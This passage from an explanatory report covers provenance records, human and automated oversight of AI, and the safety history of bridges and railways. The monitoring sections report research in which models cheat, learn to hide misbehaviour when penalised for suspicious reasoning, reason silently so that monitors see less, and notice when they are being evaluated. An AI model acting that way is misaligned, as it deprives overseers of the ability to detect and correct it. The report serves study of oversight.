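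Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes how to catch each kind of mistake. A free lookup tool shows whether a cited case exists. Somebody has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument, and a separate index shows whether a later court has overturned it. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and each takes one minute to look up and 15 minutes to read. Confirming that they all exist takes half an hour, but confirming that they support the brief takes seven and a half hours, so a lawyer in a hurry will be tempted to check only that they exist.

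Biomedical journals have no equivalent of opposing counsel to check an author's references. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit in The Lancet of 97.1 million references in papers published since January 2023. The auditors flagged 4,046 as fabricated because they couldn't find the title in any of four large databases. That is one reference in 24,000, but the rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 per 10,000 in early 2026. At the time of the audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4 per cent of the affected papers. A fake reference that nobody looks up does its author little harm, but it could harm patients if it ends up supporting a clinical guideline.

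### Build records for software

Software teams keep two main kinds of record. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. The other kind records how the source code became the finished file. The best-known standard for this second kind is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google introduced in 2021.

1. A build service fetches a particular version of the source code and builds the program.
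2. The service calculates a hash of the finished file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. It writes a statement containing the hash, the source version, the build instructions and its own identity.
4. It signs the statement with a cryptographic key.
5. Before installing the program, the buyer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and confirms that the source and the build service are the expected ones.

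SLSA's first build level requires only that the record exists. The second requires a hosted service to sign it, and the third requires the service to prevent the build from accessing the signing key.

An ordinary signature shows who released a program but not how they built it. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had inserted malicious code into updates from the software company SolarWinds during the build. SolarWinds then signed the updates, so customers' computers accepted them. A build record makes that kind of attack harder, but it is only as trustworthy as the service that signs it.

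Provenance records also do not protect against a dishonest developer. In 2024 an engineer found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Part of the malicious code was in the release file but not in the public source code, a mismatch that a build record can expose. But a trusted maintainer of the project had planted the back door, and he could have avoided the mismatch by putting all the malicious code in the public source.

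Companies mostly learn the value of listing their software's components after an incident. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in the logging component Log4j in December 2021, many companies didn't know which of their programs contained it. Those with complete, current lists could search them, while others had to inspect their programs one by one. Suppose the lists cost $5,000 a year to maintain and save $100,000 each time such a flaw is disclosed. They pay for themselves if that happens more than once every 20 years, but a manager who has never dealt with such a flaw may cut them after three years without one.

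Neither record changes how the program runs, so both count as additions under the removal test. Buyers can still include them in the specification. The US government began doing this for its suppliers in 2021, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require a bill of materials for most products with digital elements from December 2027.

### Labels on AI-made media

Content Credentials are signed records for pictures, video and sound. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), oversees the standard. The camera, editing program or AI generator writes a statement of what it did, adds a hash of the content and signs both. Programs that edit the file later can add their own statements. A platform or a viewer's software can then check the signatures and display the history.

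The Washington Post, in a test reproduced by the AI Incident Database, calls this metadata tamperproof. Any change to it breaks the signature, but anyone can remove the metadata. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. Google's SynthID makes imperceptible changes to an image's pixels, a video's frames or a recording's sound wave, and a detector looks for the pattern. According to AI Productivity's *AI Content Labeling Systems Face Their Biggest Test Yet*, the signal is supposed to survive compression and cropping. A watermark carries much less information than a credential, and a person checking a picture needs the right company's detector. In August 2026 Indicator reported that it had found detectors for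 only six of 13 AI companies and had fooled all but one of them.

Adding a label puts little burden on a generator. When Google tested a text watermark on nearly 20 million answers from Gemini, users rated them about as highly as unwatermarked answers. Coordination is the bigger burden, because a label is useful only if the platforms where people see the content read and show it.

Platforms often fail to label AI-made content, even when they have promised to. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a March 2026 audit, a reporter posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had made this promise. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Mismatched standards caused some of the failures. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in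 progress*, Meta's generator recorded the AI origin in a field that Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not examine.

A dead link is the closest equivalent to a missing label. More than 94 per cent of the links from leading models worked in Onweller and colleagues' test, whereas the best platforms showed only two thirds of the labels. That fits the argument about who benefits, though more parties also have to handle the labels. Even with weak incentives, every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit, in October 2025.

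Some creators gain from labeling their work. A news agency can use Content Credentials to show that its photographs came from a camera, which makes them worth more. Someone who wants people to think an AI-generated picture is real has no such incentive to label it "made with AI".

Patchy labelling also makes the absence of a label almost meaningless. If 10 per cent of the pictures on a platform are AI-made and the platform labels half of those, about 5 per cent of the unlabelled pictures are AI-made. At Instagram's rate in the audit, the figure would be nearly 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent for all pictures on the platform.

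### Origin and truth

The usual objection to all three records is that origin has nothing to do with truth or quality. A properly signed program can be full of bugs, a photograph with valid credentials can be staged, and a real court decision can be irrelevant to the argument it is cited to support.

This is correct, so no record of origin can replace a check. But a record shows the person checking where to look. Boies Schiller could expose the errors in the Prince motion because the motion named the cases it relied on. If it had only asserted that "courts have generally held" something, the opponents would have had to search the case law to refute it. Similarly, a link to the outdated wiki page behind an AI tool's bad advice could help the Amazon engineer who followed it.

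Sourced claims also seem to be somewhat more accurate. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 for factuality when the attached citation supported them and 3.33 when only an uncited search result supported them. Claims supported by neither scored lower. The difference between cited and uncited support is small, and claims that are easy to source may also be easier to get right.

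The reply fails if readers treat a citation as proof that someone has checked the claim. A report with 60 links looks more thorough than one with ten, but if nobody opens them, the links only make readers more confident.

### Legal duties to label AI output

Legislators have concentrated on media labels, the record with the weakest commercial case.

| Place | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
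| China | Generators add visible and hidden labels, and platforms check for them | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea | Companies disclose that generative AI made the output | 22 January 2026 |
| India | Platforms label synthetic media | 20 February 2026 |
| Vietnam | Providers mark AI-made sound, images and video | 1 March 2026 |
| European Union | Generators mark output in machine-readable form, and those who publish deepfakes disclose them | 2 August 2026, with marking deferred to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
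| California | Large generators embed origin data | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Large platforms detect origin data and show it to users | 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a chatbot to cite its sources. In court filings, where other people rely on the citations, some courts make the filer responsible for checking them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

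The marking duty in the European AI Act applies to the companies that provide generators, not to the platforms that display their output, so it would have fixed only some of the failures in Indicator's audit. Even if a generator marks every picture correctly, viewers will see no label if the platform ignores or deletes the mark. California's duty on platforms may therefore matter more than its duty on generators.

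## Human and automated oversight

A record of origin can show the refund shop's employee where to look, but she can prevent a wrong payment only if she checks it before the money is sent and has the power to stop it. Supervision adds to a system's capability when the supervisor improves some of its results. If she approves everything, the shop pays her wages but gets the same decisions it would have had without her.

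### What a supervisor needs

Four conditions have to hold before the employee can catch a bad decision.

- She can see the relevant facts for herself, such as the order and the photograph of the kettle, and not only the agent's summary of them.
- She has time to look at them before the payment goes out.
- She can tell a good decision from a bad one.
- She has the power to stop or change it.

Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another, because the shares multiply. Suppose she has the facts in 90 per cent of the bad cases, has time to examine 80 per cent of those, recognises 70 per cent of the errors she examines, and is free to overrule the agent on 95 per cent of those she recognises. She then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95, or 48 per cent, of the bad decisions. If the shop doubles her caseload and she can examine only 40 per cent, the figure falls to 24 per cent, even if her judgement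 is as good as before.

AI developers struggle to meet some of these conditions inside their own companies. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. Coding agents submit their work with an explanation of what they did and why, and human reviewers tend to accept it instead of examining the facts independently. OpenAI says that it monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrives roughly 30 minutes after the event, which is too late to block a change, though often soon enough to undo one. At Anthropic, people review about thirty summaries a week.

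### Bainbridge's ironies and Woods's double bind

Engineers met these problems in chemical plants and cockpits long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Supervising an automated plant weakens the abilities an operator needs for the job. Manual skill fades without practice, yet an operator who has to take over probably faces an abnormal situation that calls for more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, which nobody can do in an emergency. People also can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than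 about half an hour, however motivated they are. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge thought the worst difficulty was judging the computer's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, then checking its decisions as they happen is what she called "an impossible task" for a person, who can only judge whether they look acceptable.

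Bainbridge's remedies include some hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously. They all cost money, and the cost per intervention rises as the automation improves. If a plant spends $50,000 a year on keeping an operator in practice and he intervenes 100 times, each intervention costs $500. If better automation cuts that to one intervention a year, that one costs $50,000, which may still be worth paying if it prevents an explosion. Bainbridge saw no useful role for a person in failures that take only seconds. A plant that can fail that fast needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

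David Woods, who studied how people work with machines, described a different problem in the 1980s. An expert system, a program that applied specialists' rules, prompted a technician for measurements and then displayed a diagnosis of the faulty equipment. The technician was responsible for the repair, but the program in effect made the decision. He could in principle reject its advice, but he had little information to judge it by. Woods argued that when authority and responsibility are split this way, people tend either to always follow the machine or to always ignore it; neither habit adds anything to the system. In an experiment he ran with Emilie Roth and Kevin Bennett, technicians who worked on the problem themselves did better than those who passively supplied the program with data.

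The shop's employee would be in the same position as the technician if her manager blamed her for wrong payments but also marked her down for every refund she delayed. AI companies' public safety documents leave similar gaps. According to Help Net Security, the documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit finishes, but no role that would withdraw the approval. A company may well have given someone that job without saying so publicly.

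### Evidence of over-reliance

Recent medical studies suggest that people rely on AI advice more than they should. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of the advice that one group received. That group scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. Real advice is rarely wrong half the time, so the size of the drop won't carry over to a clinic, but the training clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

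Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of the fading skill that Bainbridge described. They studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may explain the drop.

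A commentary in Social Europe argues that the danger of careless review comes later, when AI tools are good. Office workers say they are careful now, and the commentary cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which 77 per cent said they reviewed AI-assisted work more closely than work done by hand, and 57 per cent of managers had fixed or redone work by colleagues who relied on AI too heavily. In 2023 the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI summary saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot, when he had in fact posed for a photographer. At the papers the commentator works with, an editor now reads every summary before publication. If one summary in 1,000 contains a serious error and an editor reads 20 a day, she will see one about every 50 working days, and may have stopped expecting it.

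An employer could plant false errors to keep an operator alert. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting the computer.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Oversight can work well when people and software each do the work they are suited to. One example is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, whose final results Jessie Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

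Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. In interim results, the software had cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, which gave radiologists more time for the images that needed it. The radiologists could see each image themselves, had years of training in reading such images, and made the final decision.

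The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection rates. Those rates are the share of all cancers, including those doctors diagnosed between screenings, that screening found. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings (82 against 93). That 12 per cent reduction was not statistically significant. The next screening would have found some of the additional cancers, and some might never have caused harm.

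The trial also had no group in which the software decided alone. It shows that radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, but not that they did better than the AI would have done by itself.

### When the combination does worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pools 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone. They did worse on the stricter comparison, which was with either people alone or AI alone, whichever performed better. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising, though far fewer experiments tested them.

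Two of the experiments show that the benefit of adding a person depends on whether that person can tell when to overrule the AI. In one, people had to identify birds in photographs. They were right 81 per cent of the time alone and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent because people who knew birds could tell when to overrule the AI. In the other, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone managed only 55 per cent. Together they scored 69 per cent, because people who couldn't recognise a fake review overruled the AI when it was right.

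Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrules. The accuracy of the combination is a(1 − w) + (1 − a)h, so she improves on the AI only if

(1 − a)h > aw.

Suppose she corrects 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrules 3 per cent of correct answers.

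| AI alone | AI with this supervisor |
|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 93.3% |
| 95% | 95.2% |
| 99% | 96.6% |

The same person, with the same skill, goes from a large asset to a liability as the AI improves.

The cost of each error matters as well as the number of errors. If a refund agent is 99 per cent accurate and handles 1,000 requests, the reviewer would correct six errors and introduce about 30. If each error she corrects would have cost the shop $200 and each wrong override costs it $5, she saves $1,200 and loses $150. But paying her $5 a request to review all 1,000 would cost $5,000, so the shop should send her only the doubtful ones.

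Later medical trials fit the pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, doctors working with a system built for collaboration did clearly better than doctors without AI, but no better than the model alone. As models improve, more tasks will presumably fall into the bottom rows of the table. Supervisors may then do more good by choosing which cases to examine, as in the Swedish trial, than by second-guessing every answer.

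### Teams of AI agents

One response to the limits of human attention is to have AI agents check each other, since software doesn't get bored. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one untreated cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The two goals were incompatible by design. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it could catch at most half of the cases.

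The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model by itself is therefore a poor way to predict how a team of copies will behave.

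Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts and were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which may have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. The explanation also fitted the news recommender less well.

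The most dependable remedy for the gap combined a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, with a named safety lead who could change any file. The specification alone helped modestly, and the lead alone helped unevenly. Mutual review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, or adding a group chat, though the chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task.

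Woods's argument is a plausible explanation. The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and had the authority to change it, while a reviewer could only request changes to one part. In another version, programmers had to report their concerns to the manager, who could read the files but not edit them.

A team that catches more sepsis has to spend more on treatment. A hospital that required 95 per cent detection would count the safety lead as part of the team's capability, while one concerned mostly with its budget would count it as an expense.

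### The monitorability tax

Developers also use a separate model to watch an agent and raise an alarm. How well this works depends on the agent as well as the monitor. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

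Much of that evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one OpenAI model to monitor another for two known kinds of cheating. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it had the reasoning, and 60 per cent when it had only the actions and answers.

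*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compares models by multiplying the share of bad behaviour that a monitor flags by the share of acceptable behaviour that it lets through. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common bad behaviour is, which makes comparisons fair, but it doesn't show how much work the alarms will create. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of the bad tasks and 1 per cent of the others. Its score is an excellent 0.94, but it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so investigators will find nothing wrong about 11 times out of 12.

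OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model performs almost as well and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. OpenAI calls the extra computing and the slight loss of performance a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once and tested performance only on maths, science and coding, so the size of the tax elsewhere is uncertain. The comparison also leaves out the longer wait for an answer.

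Baker and colleagues had used the term for a broader sacrifice. If developers penalise a model for suspicious reasoning during training, it can learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. To keep the reasoning informative, developers may have to avoid training it directly, even where such training would make the model cheaper or better.

Bainbridge had proposed much the same trade-off in 1983. If a person has to monitor a computer's decisions, she wrote, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient.

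Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when they could ask the agent follow-up questions and read its reasoning about them. A developer can do this only for the cases someone wants to examine, so it doesn't require extra computing on every task. The two-stage classifiers similarly reserve the check that uses more computing for suspicious traffic.

### AISI's findings in December 2026

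OpenAI found in 2025 that most of the models it tested could be monitored easily enough, and that large amounts of training hadn't made them noticeably harder to monitor. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

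One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. Monitors have less reasoning to read when a model can do more without writing it out. Recent models can also better control what they write when researchers instruct them to, although AISI has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

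Tests have also become harder to interpret. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of the runs in one pre-release test. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra drew about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, but fewer warnings are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the monitor has less information.

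AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. If they continue, developers will probably have to give up more performance to keep the same quality of monitoring, while the work they give to agents becomes more important.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

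European law will make human oversight compulsory for some systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people for credit. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
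- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

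These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

The two articles cover most of what supervisors need, including Woods's point about authority. Neither specifies how long supervisors should have for each decision or what share of errors they should catch. A company could therefore train its supervisors, give them a stop button and still send them more cases than they can read.

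Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after reviewing 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect, so the requirement makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts blame from the institution that chose the system to the employee who uses it. The experiments on over-reliance support the critics of Article 14 who fear that oversight will be a formality. The Swedish trial is a reason not to give up on oversight altogether, though in that case the organisers measured whether the arrangement worked.

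Green would require an agency that wanted to rely on human oversight to show first that its staff could provide it. A company could test this cheaply by adding past cases with known answers, unannounced, to a trial run and counting how many of the system's errors the overseers correct and how many of its correct decisions they wrongly change.

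## How bridges, railways, aircraft and software services treat safety

Green's demand that people show a safeguard works before they rely on it is ordinary practice in aviation, and bridge builders and railways adopted a similar practice after many accidents. We can also use the history of these fields to test the comparison Kohli accepted, in which nobody needs to add that a bridge should stay up, since American railways in the nineteenth century bought many bridges that collapsed.

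### How many bridges fell

In slides hosted by the computing association USENIX, the computer scientist David Patterson tells software engineers that a quarter of iron truss railway bridges failed in the 1800s. He gives no source, and the figure looks much too high if "failed" means "collapsed". *Engineering Success and Disaster* (Aldrich, 1999) uses counts that engineers made at the time. Of about 24,450 American iron railway bridges longer than 20 feet, 11 failed in 1888 and 1889, or one in 4,445 a year. The annual rate for wooden bridges was one in 726.

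At the rate for iron bridges, fewer than 1 per cent of bridges would fall in 30 years. For a quarter to fall, the rate would have to be about 40 times as high. The counts leave out some accidents, and earlier iron bridges may have fallen more often, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Patterson's figure of a quarter may include bridges that railways pulled down because trains had become too heavy for them.

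The lower rate still meant frequent disasters. In 1887 the engineer George Vose, in *Bridge Disasters in America*, put the total at forty or more a year, including road bridges. Anyone could open a bridge factory, use poor iron and sell to officials who wanted the lowest price. Vose tells of county commissioners in New England who asked a well-known engineer to supervise a new bridge. The engineer told them the design was unsafe and refused to work on it unless they changed it. The commissioners built it anyway because it was cheap, and later cited the fact that it hadn't fallen as proof of their judgement.

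People sold unsafe bridges as bridges, and buyers accepted them. This counts against the view that the word "bridge" has always implied a structure that stays up.

### What a safety margin buys

A bridge's safety factor is the load that would break it divided by the load it is meant to carry. In December 1876 a bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed under an express train, killing 89 people. According to Aldrich, investigators found that one of the bridge's main members had a factor of 1.6, when sound practice required at least five.

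A safety margin protects a bridge against bad iron and arithmetic mistakes, and lets a railway run heavier trains later. The Baltimore & Ohio used 52.6-ton engines in 1873 and 80.4-ton engines by the 1890s. If the load on a bridge rose in the same proportion, a safety factor of 1.6 would fall to 1.05, leaving the bridge close to breaking, while a factor of five would fall to 3.3, which is still enough to carry the new engines.

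Whether a stronger bridge was worth the extra cost depended on the interest rate. The bridge engineer Albert Robinson calculated that, at 5 per cent interest, building a stronger bridge around 1882 would have been cheaper than reinforcing a weak one in 1897, for spans up to 100 feet. Aldrich notes that at 8 per cent most of the stronger bridges wouldn't have paid. Over 15 years, $1,000 grows to $2,079 at 5 per cent and $3,172 at 8 per cent, so a railway short of capital had a good reason to buy the weaker bridge.

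The Eads Bridge in St Louis, which opened in 1874, shows how safety can be both an added cost and part of a system's capability. Petroski (2016), in *“Good Enough” Bridges Aren’t Good Enough*, estimates that it cost at least twice as much as a bridge that was merely good enough. The bridge company went bankrupt within a year of the opening. Brown, in *Not the Eads Bridge*, points out that civil engineers of the time condemned the final cost and most of the design. The people who paid for the bridge mostly didn't benefit from it, but it is still in use, whereas railways often had to strengthen or replace ordinary iron bridges after a decade or two.

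### An argument about the word "failed"

American bridges were light, and builders joined the main parts with pins instead of rivets. This made them quick to put up, but if a derailed wagon knocked out one post, the whole bridge could collapse. Aldrich finds that bridges failed most often because trains knocked them down. In 1887 a Baltimore & Ohio locomotive knocked a cow into a bridge, causing it to collapse.

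When a train hit a bridge and brought it down, many leading engineers denied that the bridge had failed. Mathias Forney, who edited the Railroad Gazette, defended American iron bridges in 1874 partly by arguing that three of those that fell had been hit by trains rather than giving way under a load. Theodore Cooper asked in 1889 whether anyone seriously wanted bridges that could withstand the impact of a train. Charles Stowell, New York State's bridge engineer, replied that as long as trains ran into bridges, a safe bridge had to be designed for it. He expected such a collapse to discredit the builder one day.

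The two sides agreed about the strength of the iron but disagreed about what a bridge should be designed to withstand. Cooper thought it only had to carry trains that stayed on the rails, while Stowell thought it also had to survive derailments. Stowell largely won. For short spans, engineers in the 1890s switched from light pin-connected bridges to riveted ones. Aldrich thinks this safer design became standard in large part because cheaper steel and pneumatic rivet guns had lowered its cost.

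### How inquiries and codes filled in the specification

Early public inspection didn't achieve much. An engineer working for Connecticut's railroad commissioners declared the Tariffville bridge safe two months before it fell in 1878 and killed 13 people. In 1873, the American Society of Civil Engineers set up a committee on bridge accidents, which produced four competing reports and dissolved a few weeks before the Ashtabula bridge collapsed.

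Written specifications did more. George Morison of the Erie Railroad printed the first detailed set in 1873, and other large railways copied the idea. The specifications set the loads a designer had to assume and the maximum stress on each part, and required tests of the materials. In 1884 New York asked for drawings and stress calculations for every railway bridge in the state and hired Stowell to check them. Many companies strengthened their bridges before sending in the plans. Massachusetts required regular expert inspection after a bridge near Boston collapsed in 1887. Its railways' yearly spending on bridge repair and renewal rose from about $1.1 million in the early 1880s to $1.8 million in 1888.

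Aldrich's figures show an average of 24 bridge accidents a year in 1873–77, 38 in 1888–92 and 25 in 1896–1900. The country had many more bridges and trains by the last period, so the accident rate had fallen, though this took a generation.

British engineers learned about wind loads in the same way. The Tay Bridge in Scotland blew down in a gale in December 1879 with a train on it, and everyone on board died. According to *Wind Theory*, a page on a website about the disaster, the bridge's designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for 10 pounds of wind pressure per square foot, while French and American engineers were using 40 to 50. Ten years before the collapse, Bouch had asked the government's railway inspector for advice and been told he could ignore wind on open lattice girders with spans up to 200 feet, according to *Court of Inquiry Findings*. He later lengthened the main spans to as much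 as 245 feet to save the cost of a pier.

The inquiry blamed Bouch for bad design, construction and maintenance. But two of its three members also reported that neither the Board of Trade, the government department responsible, nor the engineering profession had any rule about wind on railway structures, and they asked for one. Open University's *5.13 Conclusion of the BoT enquiry* reproduces that passage. Engineers had known for decades that wind destroys bridges, but nobody had specified how much wind pressure a railway bridge must withstand. A committee soon settled on 56 pounds per square foot.

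Parliament then had government inspectors examine the new Forth Bridge at every stage and report four times a year. According to the Open University's *6.2 Forth Bridge*, the finished bridge was at least twice as secure as it needed to be. It opened in 1890 and still carries trains.

People can also stop following a rule once they forget the reason for it. Petroski (2007) describes how John Roebling studied suspension bridges that wind had wrecked and concluded that a deck needs weight, stiffness and stays to hold it steady. Later designers dropped the stays, then the stiffening, then the weight, and for decades nothing went wrong. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, light and slender even by the standards of its day, shook apart in the wind in 1940, a few months after it opened.

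### Brakes and signals

A train must be able to stop within the distance that the driver can see or the signals guarantee is clear, so its brakes limit how fast it can safely go. If the brakes slow it at a steady rate a, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v. Its highest safe speed for a stopping distance d is therefore √(2ad). With 600 metres to stop and brakes that slow the train by 0.25 metres per second every second, the limit is about 39 miles an hour. Brakes four times as strong raise it to about 77.

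In the 1860s brakemen worked the brakes by turning a handwheel on each carriage. A continuous brake lets the driver work all of them at once. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, explains the automatic version, which George Westinghouse invented:

1. The locomotive pumps compressed air through a pipe that runs the length of the train, filling a reservoir on each carriage and keeping the brakes off.
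2. To stop, the driver lets air out of the pipe.
3. A valve on each carriage detects the drop in pressure and lets air from the reservoir push the brakes on.
4. If the train breaks in two, the pipe breaks as well, so both halves stop by themselves.

In Westinghouse's earlier version, raising the pressure applied the brakes, so a broken pipe left the train with none.

Better brakes allowed longer and heavier trains, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. Passenger trains were reaching 50 to 60 miles an hour by the late 1880s. Such brakes seem to be part of a train's capability rather than an addition to it, because a train without them would have to go slower.

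Railways were much slower to fit the same brake to freight trains. In 1889, about 92 per cent of American passenger carriages had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8 per cent of the roughly one million freight cars did. Freight cars passed from one company's trains to another's, so a railway that fitted brakes to its own cars got little benefit until other railways did too. The early brake also acted too slowly at the back of a long train, so the rear cars ran into the front ones. Westinghouse fixed this in 1887. Some western railways with steep mountain lines had fitted the brakes before then, presumably because they needed them most.

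Congress made air brakes compulsory in 1893, and many railways asked for more time. The economic historian Albert Fishlow later found that air brakes raised productivity much less than steel rails did, and suggested that it had been rational for freight railways to delay adopting them. Usselman replies that managers at the time didn't know what the economic effects would be. If Fishlow is right, air brakes were closer to a cost for many freight companies, even though they expanded what passenger trains could do.

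British railways argued about brakes for years. A royal commission had engineers compare eight kinds in some seventy test runs. An account in the Catskill Archive calls these tests part of the "battle of the brakes". The argument ended after an accident near Armagh, in Ireland, in June 1889. An excursion train stalled on a hill, and the crew divided it. Its brakes were continuous but not automatic, so uncoupling the carriages released them, and the rear part rolled back into the next train, killing eighty people. Within three months Parliament had given the Board of Trade power to require automatic brakes on passenger trains, along with block signalling.

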